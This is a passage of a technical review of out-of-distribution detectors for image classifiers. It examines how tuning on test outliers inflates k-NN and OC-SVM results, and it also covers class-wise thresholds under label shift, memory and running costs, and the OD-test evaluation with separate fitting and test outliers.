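2. Fit a detector for every combination of settings in a grid.
3. Keep the combination with "the best performance on the test set".

Several earlier papers had reported poor results for learned detectors. Guarrera and colleagues suspected that bad settings were to blame, so they wanted to know how well the detectors could do with good settings.

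A best-case analysis of this kind supports some conclusions much better than others. Let $m(\theta)$ be a detector's missed detection rate with settings $\theta$, let $G$ be the grid, and let $\hat\theta$ be the settings from $G$ that a developer picks without seeing the outliers. Then

$$\min_{\theta \in G} m(\theta) \le m(\hat\theta).$$

If energy has a lower rate than the learned detector at its best setting, it also has a lower rate than the learned detector at any setting the developer might pick. If energy has a higher rate, good settings for the learned detector exist, but it could still do worse than energy in practice because the developer may have no way to find them.

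Other researchers object to ranking methods by such numbers. Soenen, Van Wolputte and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Hyperparameter Tuning on the Comparative Evaluation*, describe it as a version of tuning on the test set, which is generally considered unsound. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), which is about systems that answer questions about images, argues that the practice defeats the purpose of an OOD benchmark, which is to simulate a situation where the test distribution is unknown.

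### The size of the search

The detectors got very unequal amounts of tuning:

| Detector | Settings tried | Combinations | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 14 values of $k$, 5 metrics, 3 ways of combining distances | 210 | 168 |
| OC-SVM | 4 kernels, 12 values of $\nu$, 21 values of $\gamma$ | 1,008 | 504 with ten classes, 528 with 43 |
| ODIN | $T = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ | 1 | 1 |
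| Mahalanobis | $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ | 1 | 1 |
| Max-logit, energy | No search | 1 | 1 |

The last column leaves out duplicates, assuming that all settings outside the grid stayed at their defaults. One of the five k-NN metrics is the Minkowski distance, which at its default of $p = 2$ is the Euclidean distance, so it repeats all 42 Euclidean combinations.

The OC-SVM grid has more duplicates. The linear kernel doesn't use $\gamma$, and in the cubic kernel $\gamma$ doesn't affect the ranking, so each of these kernels has only 12 distinct combinations instead of 252. The "auto" setting in scikit-learn sets $\gamma$ to one divided by the number of inputs, which for ten logits is 0.1, a value already in the grid.

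Guarrera and colleagues limited their search by choosing one combination per classifier and using it for all the outlier sets, whereas ODIN's inventors chose new settings for each outlier set. Choosing a combination separately for each set would have made the learned detectors look at least as good, and probably better.

The comparison with ODIN is the least even. ODIN's inventors searched over 210 combinations of settings, nominally as many as in the k-NN grid, but here ODIN ran with only one. k-NN leads ODIN by 5 and 3 points on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a search of the same size for ODIN would quite possibly have removed that lead. Max-logit has nothing to tune, and energy has only its temperature, which Liu and colleagues recommend leaving at 1.

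### Luck in the search and fit to the outliers

Picking the best of many results can make a detector look better than it is simply because some combination was lucky. This effect is small here. For a missed detection rate of 0.35 measured on 10,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.005.$$

The average over all 19 outlier sets is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.002 given the sizes of the sets. If all 168 distinct k-NN combinations were equally good and had independent errors, the best-scoring one would typically look better than it is by 2.7 standard errors, or about half a percentage point. The real effect is probably smaller, because all the combinations score the same images, so their errors tend to be correlated. Picking the best combination by chance can't explain k-NN's leads of 3 and 6 points over energy on CIFAR-10, but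 chance matters more for OC-SVM's one-point lead on the WideResNet.

The larger concern is that the settings suit these particular outliers. Suppose one combination of settings misses 30% of scenes and 50% of textures, while another misses 40% of both. If three quarters of the test outliers are textures, the averages are 45% and 40%, so the search keeps the second combination. A system that then encounters only scenes will miss 40% of them instead of 30%. Adding a million test images in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the averages would stay about the same and the search would still keep the second combination.

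The choice of outliers can matter a lot. In the published rates for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, k-NN leads energy by 3.4 points on average, but its lead on single outlier sets ranges from −3 to 10 points. If the 19 sets are treated as random draws from a larger pool of possible outliers, the average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, several times the error from sampling images. This figure excludes the effect of tuning, which favours k-NN on exactly these sets.

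Later benchmarks reduce the problem by tuning on separate outliers. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues set aside 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, for tuning. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also requires that the tuning and test outliers share no classes, and warns that tuning on test samples can give overly optimistic results. Some of the advantage may remain, because one of the outlier test sets for CIFAR also comes from Tiny ImageNet.

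### The settings that won

Guarrera and colleagues list these settings for the four classifiers they tuned:

| Classifier | $k$ | Combined distance | Metric | OC-SVM kernel | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4 | Median | Bray–Curtis | Polynomial | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 15 | Largest | Bray–Curtis | Polynomial | 0.4 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 5 | Mean | Bray–Curtis | Polynomial | 0.8 |
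| GTSRB, AlexNet | 4 | Mean | Bray–Curtis | Polynomial | 0.8 |

The list also has a row labelled "WideResNet CIFAR10 C", with a Gaussian kernel and the Minkowski distance, but no classifier in the results matches it. Every row gives $\gamma$ as 1, though that value means little for the polynomial kernels.

Several of the best-performing values lie at the edge of the grid. The smallest $k$ tested, 4, and the largest $\nu$, 0.8, each performed best for two of the four classifiers. Better values may lie outside the grid, so the reported "best case" isn't a strict limit on what k-NN and OC-SVM can do.

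**Bray–Curtis distance.** If a new input has exactly $c$ times the logits of a stored example, the formula in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, gives a distance of

$$d_{\text{BC}} = \frac{|1-c|}{1+c}.$$

The Bray–Curtis distance is 0.33 for an input with half the stored logits and 0.20 for one with one and a half times the stored logits, although the two are equally far away in Euclidean distance. With Bray–Curtis, k-NN therefore scores small logits as more anomalous than large ones that deviate equally, which makes it a little more like max-logit. The metric's success in all four searches may mean that the size of the logits was a useful signal for these outliers, although k-NN with this metric still compares the logits class by class.

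**The polynomial kernel.** An OC-SVM with a polynomial kernel may mostly measure the size of the logits. Suppose that a typical training image of class $c$ has a logit of $a$ for its own class and $-a/(K-1)$ for each of the others. If the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a new input also add up to zero, the dot product of the two vectors is $\frac{aK}{K-1}\, z_c$. With the cubic kernel, $\gamma = 1$ and equal total weight for every class, the kernel sum becomes

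$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, z) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{aK}{K-1}\right)^{3} \sum_{c=1}^{K} z_c^3 .$$

If the largest of ten logits is 9 and the rest are −1, the sum of cubes is 729 − 9 = 720, so nearly all of it comes from the largest logit. Reordering the lower logits also leaves the sum unchanged. In this idealised case, the OC-SVM's score does not depend on which class comes second, even though the main reason for fitting a detector to the whole vector was to use that information.

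The results on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet fit this explanation. OC-SVM is within 2 points of energy on 15 of the 19 outlier sets, while k-NN is that close on only 10.

The resemblance no longer holds when classes have logits of different sizes. If one class's typical logits are half as large as those of the others, its own images get about 1/64 of the usual kernel sum, because the kernel cubes the product of two vectors that are both half as large. A single threshold may then reject many familiar images of that class, and keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold that lets more outliers through. This may partly explain why OC-SVM does so badly on house numbers and road signs. Giving each class its own threshold lowers OC-SVM's missed detection rate from 0.14 to 0.08 on house numbers and from 0.83 to 0.66 on road signs.

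A high $\nu$ keeps the training vectors' weights nearly equal, so fitting can do little to compensate for a class with small logits. At $\nu = 0.8$, no vector can have more than 1.25 times the average weight, compared with ten times at $\nu = 0.1$. High values sometimes work best elsewhere too. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, note that theory suggests a value near 0.05, to match the low expected share of anomalies, but they found that about 0.75 worked best on a dataset of vehicles.

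### Losses despite the advantage

Guarrera and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100, so the losses there aren't best-case results. A separate search for settings might have narrowed energy's lead over k-NN, or even reversed it.

The road-sign classifier did get its own search. If that search minimised the single-threshold rate, no combination in the grid would have closed k-NN's 17-point gap to energy. A $k$ below 4 might have helped, but a small extension of the grid seems unlikely to close such a large gap.

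OC-SVM's result on the same classifier is harder to interpret, because the best of more than 500 distinct combinations of settings still did far worse than max-softmax. Perhaps no combination suits these logits. Or the search may have maximised a different measure, such as AUROC, or the results with class-wise thresholds. Guarrera and colleagues refer only to the best "performance", and they use the same settings for both kinds of threshold, which may not be the best for each.

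### How much worse the detectors do with ordinary settings

Guarrera and colleagues don't report results for k-NN or OC-SVM with default settings, so their gain from tuning is unknown. The best available evidence comes mostly from anomaly detection on tables of measurements. Soenen and colleagues compared ways of choosing settings on 16 such datasets and found these average AUROCs:

| How the settings were chosen | k-NN | OC-SVM |
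|---|---|---|
| Best for each dataset, using the true labels | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Best single choice for all 16 datasets | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Defaults | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Tuned on a small labelled sample of each dataset | 0.84 | 0.75 |

OC-SVM beats k-NN only in the first row. Switching from the best settings to the defaults lowers its score by 0.11, compared with 0.04 for k-NN. Tuning on a small labelled sample helps k-NN but makes OC-SVM worse than its defaults, because settings that work on the sample often fail on the rest of the data. The average gap between performance on the sample and on the rest of the data was 0.164 for OC-SVM and 0.041 for k-NN.

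The second row is probably closest to what Guarrera and colleagues did, since they also chose one combination for many sets of outliers. Judging by that row, their tuning may have inflated k-NN's results only slightly and OC-SVM's somewhat more. But these figures are AUROCs on other kinds of data, and a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in the missed detection rate.

Škvára and colleagues found an even stronger dependence on settings. On 40 tabular datasets, OC-SVM had the best average rank when its kernel and other settings were chosen using labelled anomalies. Fixing the kernel to Gaussian and $\nu$ to 0.5 lowered its average AUROC by 0.06 and worsened its average rank from 2.9 to 8.1. Most of the benefit of tuning came from trying other kernels. With only a few labelled anomalies, OC-SVM often did worse with tuning than with its default settings, whereas k-NN's performance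 declined slowly as labelled anomalies became fewer.

They also suggest that as more anomalies become available for tuning, the task approaches ordinary supervised classification, with the settings acting as the fitted parameters. This applies quite directly to a search over hundreds of combinations on the test outliers. An OC-SVM fitted only to ID data still uses information about the outliers if its kernel was chosen to detect them.

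Other studies also find that k-NN is fairly robust to the choice of settings. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Klüttermann, Gupta and Müller chose settings on 498 datasets and tested them on 121 others. This raised k-NN's average AUROC from 0.797 with the default settings to 0.806. The best $k$ was 1 (the default was 5), which also suggests that a grid starting at 4 may have been too narrow. *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023) likewise reports that k-NN's performance changes little with $k$.

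These studies provide much less evidence about the choice of metric, which may matter more for logits. The metric determines how the k-NN score changes when all the logits grow or shrink together, and changing $k$ has no comparable effect.

### Choosing settings without labelled outliers

One way to tune a detector without real outliers is to treat some training classes as unfamiliar. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, remove a few classes at random, train a new network on the rest and choose the settings that best separate the removed classes from the others. They repeat this with different random choices of classes, then apply the resulting settings to the original network. For CIFAR-10 they trained 50 networks this way, so the method takes far more computation than a simple grid search.

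The test of tuning on removed classes used a k-NN detector that reads features, with $k$ as the only setting to tune. It compared removed classes with two substitutes for real outliers that are easier to produce: images of random noise, and training images with small changes designed to mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, the three methods gave AUROCs within 0.001 of each other on every test set. Tuning on real outliers from Tiny ImageNet gave an average AUROC of 0.906 on near outliers, compared with 0.905 for removed classes.

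On ImageNet, the choice of outliers used for tuning could matter a lot. With a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, k-NN reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on a set of nature photographs when $k$ was tuned on random noise, but 0.86 when it was tuned on removed classes. With a smaller network, the two methods gave 0.62 and 0.63, so tuning on removed classes does not guarantee a good result. Mondal and colleagues also show that the ranking of detectors can change with the outliers used for tuning.

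This method is harder to apply to logits than to features because leaving out classes reduces the number of logits but not the number of feature dimensions. A network trained without three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes produces seven logits, and the best metric or kernel for seven logits may not be the best for ten.

Settings can also be chosen on other labelled datasets. *UniOD* (2025) reports that k-NN and OC-SVM did better with settings chosen this way than with their defaults, although some other methods did slightly worse. The best settings differed from one dataset to the next, which limits how much this approach can achieve.

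For OC-SVM there are also methods that need no outliers of any kind. *Online Learning with Regularized Kernel for One-class Classification* (2017) describes a check on held-out ID data that works with any kernel. If a detector should reject a share $\eta$ of familiar inputs, its rejection rate on $M$ held-out inputs must stay below

$$\eta + \sigma_{\text{thr}}\sqrt{\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{M}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{thr}}$ sets how much random variation to allow. With $\eta = 0.05$, $M = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma_{\text{thr}} = 2$, the limit is 5.4%. The developer then picks the most complex detector that passes, on the assumption that a tighter boundary around the ID data keeps out more outliers.

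Another option is to generate artificial outliers. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020) describes a grid search that minimises the average of the error rates on artificial outliers and on genuine data. Its grid has 27 combinations, and its largest $\nu$ is 0.1.

Both methods evaluate the boundary that an OC-SVM learns, but Guarrera and colleagues use only the OC-SVM's ranking. Two of the four searches selected an OC-SVM with $\nu = 0.8$, which would almost certainly fail the 5.4% check and isn't in the artificial-outlier grid. A developer who relied on either method would probably choose different settings from the published ones, and might get a worse ranking.

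k-NN is easier to use without tuning. When Škvára and colleagues had no labelled anomalies and gave the classical detectors default settings from the literature, k-NN had the best average rank on the tabular datasets. This is a good reason to prefer k-NN to OC-SVM, but it doesn't show that k-NN beats energy or max-logit, since tabular data come without a classifier whose logits those scores could use.

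## False alarms by class, label shift and running cost

After choosing a detector and its settings, a developer still has to set the threshold, usually so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted overall. The share accepted can differ greatly between classes. In Guarrera and colleagues' tests on road signs, the OC-SVM flagged almost all images of one sign as unfamiliar.

### A single threshold with two classes

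Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and trucks, and a developer sets a max-logit threshold using 1,000 held-out images of each. Trucks tend to get larger logits, so a threshold that rejects 100 of the 2,000 images might reject 90 cats and only 10 trucks. The false alarm rate would be 5% overall, but 9% for cats and 1% for trucks.

If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the ID inputs and has a false alarm rate of $r_c$, the overall rate is

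$$r = \sum_c \pi_c\, r_c .$$

If a detector falsely flags 9% of cat images and 1% of truck images, its overall false alarm rate is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 1% = 8.2% when there are nine cats for every truck. With nine trucks for every cat, the rate falls to 1.8%. A label shift like this changes how common each class is but leaves the images within each class unchanged.

Guarrera and colleagues simulated label shift on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet with 100,000 random pairs of class frequencies, one for setting the threshold and one for testing it. The false alarm rate typically moved by about one percentage point. A small change is expected, because if all mixtures of $K$ classes are equally likely and the class rates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the overall rate has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{K+1}$, or about 0.6 points here.

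Differences between classes mostly average out in random mixtures, but a real shift may consist largely of one class. If the classifier received only images from the class with the highest false alarm rate under max-logit, that rate would be 8.8%. An attacker could also overwhelm users with false alarms by sending images from a class that the detector often rejects.

### Acceptance rates by class

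The table gives the percentage of images that each detector accepts in its worst class under a single threshold. Brackets show the standard deviation across classes in percentage points.

| Classifier | Max-logit | k-NN | OC-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2 (1.89) | 88.4 (2.72) | 90.6 (2.04) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 88.9 (2.52) | 91.0 (1.85) | 91.8 (1.49) |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 91.0 (1.61) | 92.4 (1.18) | 83.4 (4.46) |
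| GTSRB, AlexNet | 75.9 (5.52) | 32.5 (13.51) | 0.8 (22.25) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8 (3.01) | 72.3 (4.61) | 84.2 (3.35) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 82.5 (3.43) | 76.7 (4.90) | 78.1 (3.86) |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 72.9 (4.82) | – | – |

Energy's false alarms are about as unevenly spread across classes as max-logit's on every classifier. The learned detectors are more even than max-logit on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, and k-NN is also more even on SVHN. On road signs, they are far less even. k-NN flags about two thirds of the images of one sign, and OC-SVM flags more than 99%. A detector with such a high false alarm rate on one sign would be unusable on a road, even if its average error rate were low. The high rates may arise because the cubic kernel gives low scores to classes with small logits.

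### What class-wise thresholds do to missed detections

Guarrera and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images predicted to be in that class. In the two-class example, the cutoff for cats falls until the detector rejects only 50 cats, and the cutoff for trucks rises until the detector rejects 50 trucks. If the classifier makes no mistakes, the false alarm rate is 5% for any mixture of cats and trucks.

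The lower cutoff for cats accepts more outliers that the classifier labels as cats, while the higher cutoff for trucks rejects more outliers that it labels as trucks. The net effect depends on how the classifier's labels for the outliers are distributed, which can be very uneven. The CIFAR-100 WideResNet assigns most house numbers to a single class, so that class's cutoff largely determines how many of them are accepted.

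These are the average missed detection rates with class-wise thresholds, with the change from a single threshold in percentage points:

| Classifier | Max-logit | k-NN | OC-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.42 (+3) | 0.38 (+3) | 0.41 (+4) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.39 (0) | 0.34 (+2) | 0.37 (+2) |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.08 (0) | 0.06 (0) | 0.08 (−6) |
| GTSRB, AlexNet | 0.35 (+2) | 0.61 (+12) | 0.66 (−17) |
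| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.71 (−2) | 0.71 (−6) | 0.76 (−1) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.69 (−3) | 0.74 (−7) | 0.76 (−3) |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.65 (+8) | – | – |

With class-wise thresholds, the rate for k-NN rises from 0.35 to 0.38 on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet and falls from 0.77 to 0.71 on the CIFAR-100 one. On road signs it rises from 0.49 to 0.61. K-NN had reached 0.49 partly by rejecting most images of some signs, so the earlier 17-point gap between k-NN and energy understated k-NN's disadvantage, and the gap is now 27 points.

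Guarrera and colleagues consider the loss in detection small and well worth accepting to spread false alarms more evenly across classes. That seems fair for CIFAR-10, but the loss of 8 points on ImageNet is substantial.

### Predicted classes and true classes

Separate thresholds for each predicted class don't fully protect against label shift, because some of the images with a given prediction belong to other classes. Suppose the classifier labels 900 cats and 100 dogs as cats, and the detector accepts 97% of these cats and 77% of these dogs, or 95% of the images overall. If dogs become five times as common, the classifier labels 500 of them as cats, and the acceptance rate falls to 90%. The problem is probably larger for the CIFAR-100 classifiers, which make more mistakes.

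Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, avoid this problem by working with true classes. For each class, they build a test that accepts at least a chosen share of the images truly in that class, and they flag an input only if every class's test rejects it. Label shift doesn't change the images within a class, so the guarantee holds for any class frequencies. The drawback is that the method misses an outlier if even one test accepts it. Two years later, Guarrera and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had discussed the issue before.

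### Suspiciously even acceptance rates

With class-wise thresholds, every class of the ten-class classifiers has a reported acceptance rate of 94.9% or 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. These rates vary too little for images that played no part in setting the thresholds. If a detector's true acceptance rate is 95%, the rate measured on $n$ new images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/n}$, which is 0.7 points for the 1,000 test images in each CIFAR-10 class.

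Guarrera and colleagues probably set the thresholds on the same images they used to measure acceptance. The measured rate then misses 95% only because the number of accepted images has to be a whole number. The error is less than $1/n$, and if it is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is $1/(n\sqrt{12})$. The reported figures are much closer to this rounding error than to the sampling error:

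| ID data | Images per class | Sampling error | Rounding error | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| SVHN | 2,603 on average | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GTSRB | 294 on average | 1.3 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The match is looser for SVHN and GTSRB, whose classes differ in size. Two other details support the same conclusion. No class on any classifier has a rate above 95.0%, although about half the classes should exceed that rate on new images. The standard deviations are identical for max-logit, energy, k-NN and OC-SVM, which makes sense if the deviations depend only on the number of images. The conclusion is still an inference, since the paper describes a separate validation set as the usual practice.

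On new images, class-wise thresholds would be less even. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels, but the same calculation applies here. If a developer sets a threshold on $n$ images of a class and aims for a false alarm rate of $\alpha$, the variance of the class's true acceptance rate is about

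$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$, class-wise thresholds give false-alarm rates that vary between classes with a standard deviation of 0.7 points when each threshold is set on 1,000 images, 2.2 with 100 and 3.0 with 50. For a fair comparison, sampling error must also be removed from the single-threshold spreads, which leaves max-logit with about 1.8 points on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, 2.1 on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet and 3.7 on ImageNet. Class-wise thresholds would therefore make max-logit's false-alarm rates much more even on CIFAR-10 (1,000 images per class), slightly more even on ImageNet (50) and no more even on CIFAR-100 (100). They would still reduce k-NN's spread on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, from about 4.1 points to 2.2.

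### Rare classes

Some classes have too few images for a threshold of their own. A new image from the same class has a chance of $1/(n+1)$ of scoring higher than all $n$ held-out images, so even a threshold at the highest held-out score can't guarantee a false alarm rate of 5% unless $n$ is at least 19. With fewer images, the detector can guarantee that rate only by accepting every image the classifier assigns to that class, including every outlier. Nineteen images are barely enough, because the guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets, and the class's actual false alarm rate still has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%.

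A single threshold also tends to cause more false alarms on rare classes. According to *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (2024), classifiers trained on unbalanced data are less confident about images from rare classes, so detectors tend to flag those images as outliers. These classes most need their own thresholds, but they often have too little data to set them.

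Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave it to later work. As a compromise, Ding and colleagues group classes whose scores have similar distributions and set one threshold per group. For classes too rare to assign to a group, they use a threshold computed from all classes together.

Reusing training images to make up for the shortage can raise the false alarm rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that detectors calibrated on training data had 1.94 times the intended false alarm rate on new ID data, so an intended rate of 5% would become almost 10%. With k-NN, the developer also has to exclude each training image from its own neighbours, since its distance to itself is zero.

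### Memory and time

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) notes that the memory Mahalanobis needs doesn't grow with the number of training images, because the detector stores only summary statistics. The memory k-NN needs does grow, but this hardly matters on small datasets. For example, the logits of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up 2 MB at four bytes per number.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. The storage figures below are calculated at four bytes per number, and the times are the differences from energy in the measurements of Sun and colleagues:

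| Detector on ImageNet | Stored data | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | – |
| Mahalanobis, 2,048 features | 25 MB | 29 ms |
| k-NN, 2,048 features | 10.5 GB | 3.3 ms |
| k-NN, 2,048 features, 1% of the images | 0.1 GB | None measurable |
| k-NN, 1,000 logits | 5.1 GB | Not measured |
| OC-SVM, 1,000 logits, $\nu = 0.1$ | At least 0.5 GB | Not measured |

The classifier with energy takes 7 ms per image, and a full k-NN search adds almost 50% to that time. Other papers report higher times for k-NN. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 8.3 ms, and Fang and colleagues' work on kernel PCA reports 15.6 ms. Both give 20 GiB, about what the features would need at eight bytes per number. Fang and colleagues' own detector summarises the training features instead of storing them, and needs less than 0.5 ms and 100 MiB.

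Mahalanobis is slow for a method that stores so little. Multiplying by the full covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes takes about 4 billion multiplications per image, while a method that compares the image with every stored feature vector takes 2.6 billion. Transforming the features once beforehand would avoid most of this work.

The easiest way to speed up k-NN is to store fewer images. Sun and colleagues measured a missed detection rate of 54.3% with a random 1% of the training set and $k = 10$, compared with 54.7% with the full set and $k = 1{,}000$. Nobody seems to have run the same test on logits.

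### Why the ImageNet results are missing

Guarrera and colleagues attribute the missing ImageNet results for k-NN and OC-SVM to "scalability issues" without giving details. Training time is the likely obstacle for OC-SVM. scikit-learn's *One-Class SVM versus One-Class SVM using Stochastic Gradient Descent* states that training time with a kernel grows at least with the square of the number of examples. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, so one fit would take at least 650 times as long, and the grid search requires hundreds of fits. The documentation of scikit-learn's *SGDOneClassSVM* recommends the faster, approximate version based on stochastic gradient descent above roughly 10,000 examples, which even CIFAR-10 exceeds.

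k-NN needs no such training, and Sun and colleagues ran it on ImageNet features with twice as many dimensions as the logits. An exhaustive search over many settings on ordinary processors would have been slow, but a single k-NN run was feasible.

Approximate search makes k-NN practical on much larger collections. A common method, HNSW, links each stored vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query. In *NeuRoute* (2026), HNSW answered 28,084 queries per second on 100 million vectors and found 99.8% of the true neighbours. *VecDBLens* (2026) reports that HNSW keeps, on average, 98.8% of an exact search's recall. CAGRA, another graph method, keeps 99.6%, while IVFPQ, which compresses the vectors to save memory, keeps only 79%.

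Those figures are stricter than a detector requires, because k-NN uses only the distances to the neighbours, not their identities. *ANN Search* (2026) finds that reaching 95% on the identity of the neighbours takes 1.9 to 9.4 times as many distance computations as reaching 95% on a measure of their distances. However, many speed tests use queries that resemble the stored data, and outliers by definition don't. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, 2025) therefore includes eight datasets with out-of-distribution queries in its comparison of 22 search programs.

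The k-NN detectors in the main comparison measure Bray–Curtis distance, so they can't easily use these methods. In Faiss, a widely used search library, most fast methods support only Euclidean distance and the dot product, according to Faiss' *File MetricType.h*. Bray–Curtis is among the extra metrics for exhaustive search. A developer with a large training set would have to compare each input with every stored vector, store fewer vectors, or switch to Euclidean distance and accept any effect on detection.

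## Tests on outliers the detector was not tuned on

Detectors tuned or trained on one collection of outliers usually do worse on another, and the most flexible detectors tend to get worse by the most. Some detectors still beat the fixed scores on the new collection, but by a smaller margin. Most of the evidence comes from supervised detectors, which learn from labelled outliers as well as ID images, so it applies only indirectly to k-NN and OC-SVM. Guarrera and colleagues fitted those two to ID data alone and then tuned them on the test outliers.

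### Three datasets instead of two

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a procedure called OD-test that needs three datasets:

- a source dataset, which counts as ID
- fitting outliers, which the detector may use to learn or to choose its threshold
- test outliers from a different dataset, which the detector never sees beforehand.

A detector might learn to tell CIFAR-10 images from random noise, then be tested on telling them from handwritten digits. In the usual two-dataset test, the outliers used for fitting and testing are different images from the same collection.

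Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 (somewhat larger photographs). Images of letters and two kinds of random noise served only as outliers. They tested each method on 308 triplets of datasets, compared with 46 pairs in the two-dataset test. These counts imply that four of the source datasets had eight outlier sets each and two had seven, since 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 and 4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6 = 308.

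OD-test measures accuracy on equal numbers of ID images and outliers, so guessing gives 50%. The outliers used for fitting also determine the threshold, even for a fixed score. Suppose ID images have top softmax probabilities above 0.9 and the fitting outliers are noise images that score about 0.3. A cutoff of 0.6 separates them perfectly. If the test outliers score 0.7, the detector accepts them all, although a cutoff of 0.8 would separate them from the ID images. Low accuracy can therefore come from a badly placed threshold as well as from a poor ranking. Setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images avoids this error.

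### What the detectors learned from outliers

Three of the detectors in OD-test resemble those in the main comparison:

- The softmax threshold accepts an image if its top probability is high enough. Only the cutoff depends on outliers.
- ScoreSVM is a support vector machine trained on the logits.
- K-NNSVM measures the Euclidean distances from an image's pixels to its $k$ nearest training images, sorts them and feeds them to a linear support vector machine.

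Both support vector machines are ordinary two-class models, fitted to find a surface that separates ID images from labelled outliers. An OC-SVM is fitted to enclose ID data alone. K-NNSVM also differs from k-NN on logits because it compares images by their pixels, and two pictures of cats can have very different pixels but nearly the same logits. OD-test therefore included no one-class detector on logits.

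Shafaei and colleagues call ScoreSVM a generalisation of the softmax threshold. That is doubtful if the SVM is linear, which their description of it as an additional layer suggests. In the earlier example of typical cats, dogs and trucks, no flat surface could separate all three from the origin, where every logit is zero. A linear detector that accepts all three must therefore also accept an image at the origin, which the softmax threshold would reject at a much lower cutoff than the other three.

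### Results of OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues also trained a whole network to separate the source images from the outliers used for training. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. When it was set to accept almost every source image, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers, because most of what it had learned applied only to the outliers it was trained on.

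The two-dataset test overestimated the most flexible methods the most. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little warn in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2019), a later presentation of the work, that complex models easily overfit to a single pair of datasets and that such a test can pick the wrong method as the best.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images. It has only a temperature, a step size and a threshold to choose, and settings chosen on one outlier set evidently carried over to others fairly well. Still, the methods averaged only 60% to 78% accuracy on those images.

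K-NNSVM matched or beat the other methods on small greyscale images of 784 pixels, but performed close to chance on larger ones. With a single neighbour, it beat the softmax threshold on average over all triplets. Such averages can be misleading, because a developer working with photographs would have done better with ODIN.

ScoreSVM did better than two more computationally intensive methods that average several predictions. Its comparison with the softmax threshold is less clear, because the paper shows both accuracies as bars without numbers and Shafaei and colleagues don't say which was higher. The comparison therefore gives no usable figure for the gain from fitting a detector to all the logits.

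The number of classes affected accuracy more than the number of pixels did. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of images, but accuracy was considerably lower on CIFAR-100 for all methods except K-NNSVM, which doesn't use the classifier's output. A classifier with 100 classes therefore probably gives detectors less useful outputs. That can't by itself explain why k-NN on logits fell behind energy on CIFAR-100, because energy is computed from the same logits.

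### An opposite ranking on medical images

*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reused the OD-test code on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. It tested three kinds of outliers: unrelated images, badly prepared images (such as an X-ray from the wrong angle) and images of diseases missing from the training data. Again, the outliers used to fit the detectors came from different datasets than those used to test them.

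In Cao and colleagues' comparison, a binary classifier had the best average accuracy. They describe their ranking as almost the opposite of OD-test's and attribute this to the different images and tasks. But the binary classifiers differed too, since theirs was a logistic regression on features from an already trained classifier and OD-test's was an entire network trained on pixels. A logistic regression has far fewer weights to adapt to the outliers used to fit it.

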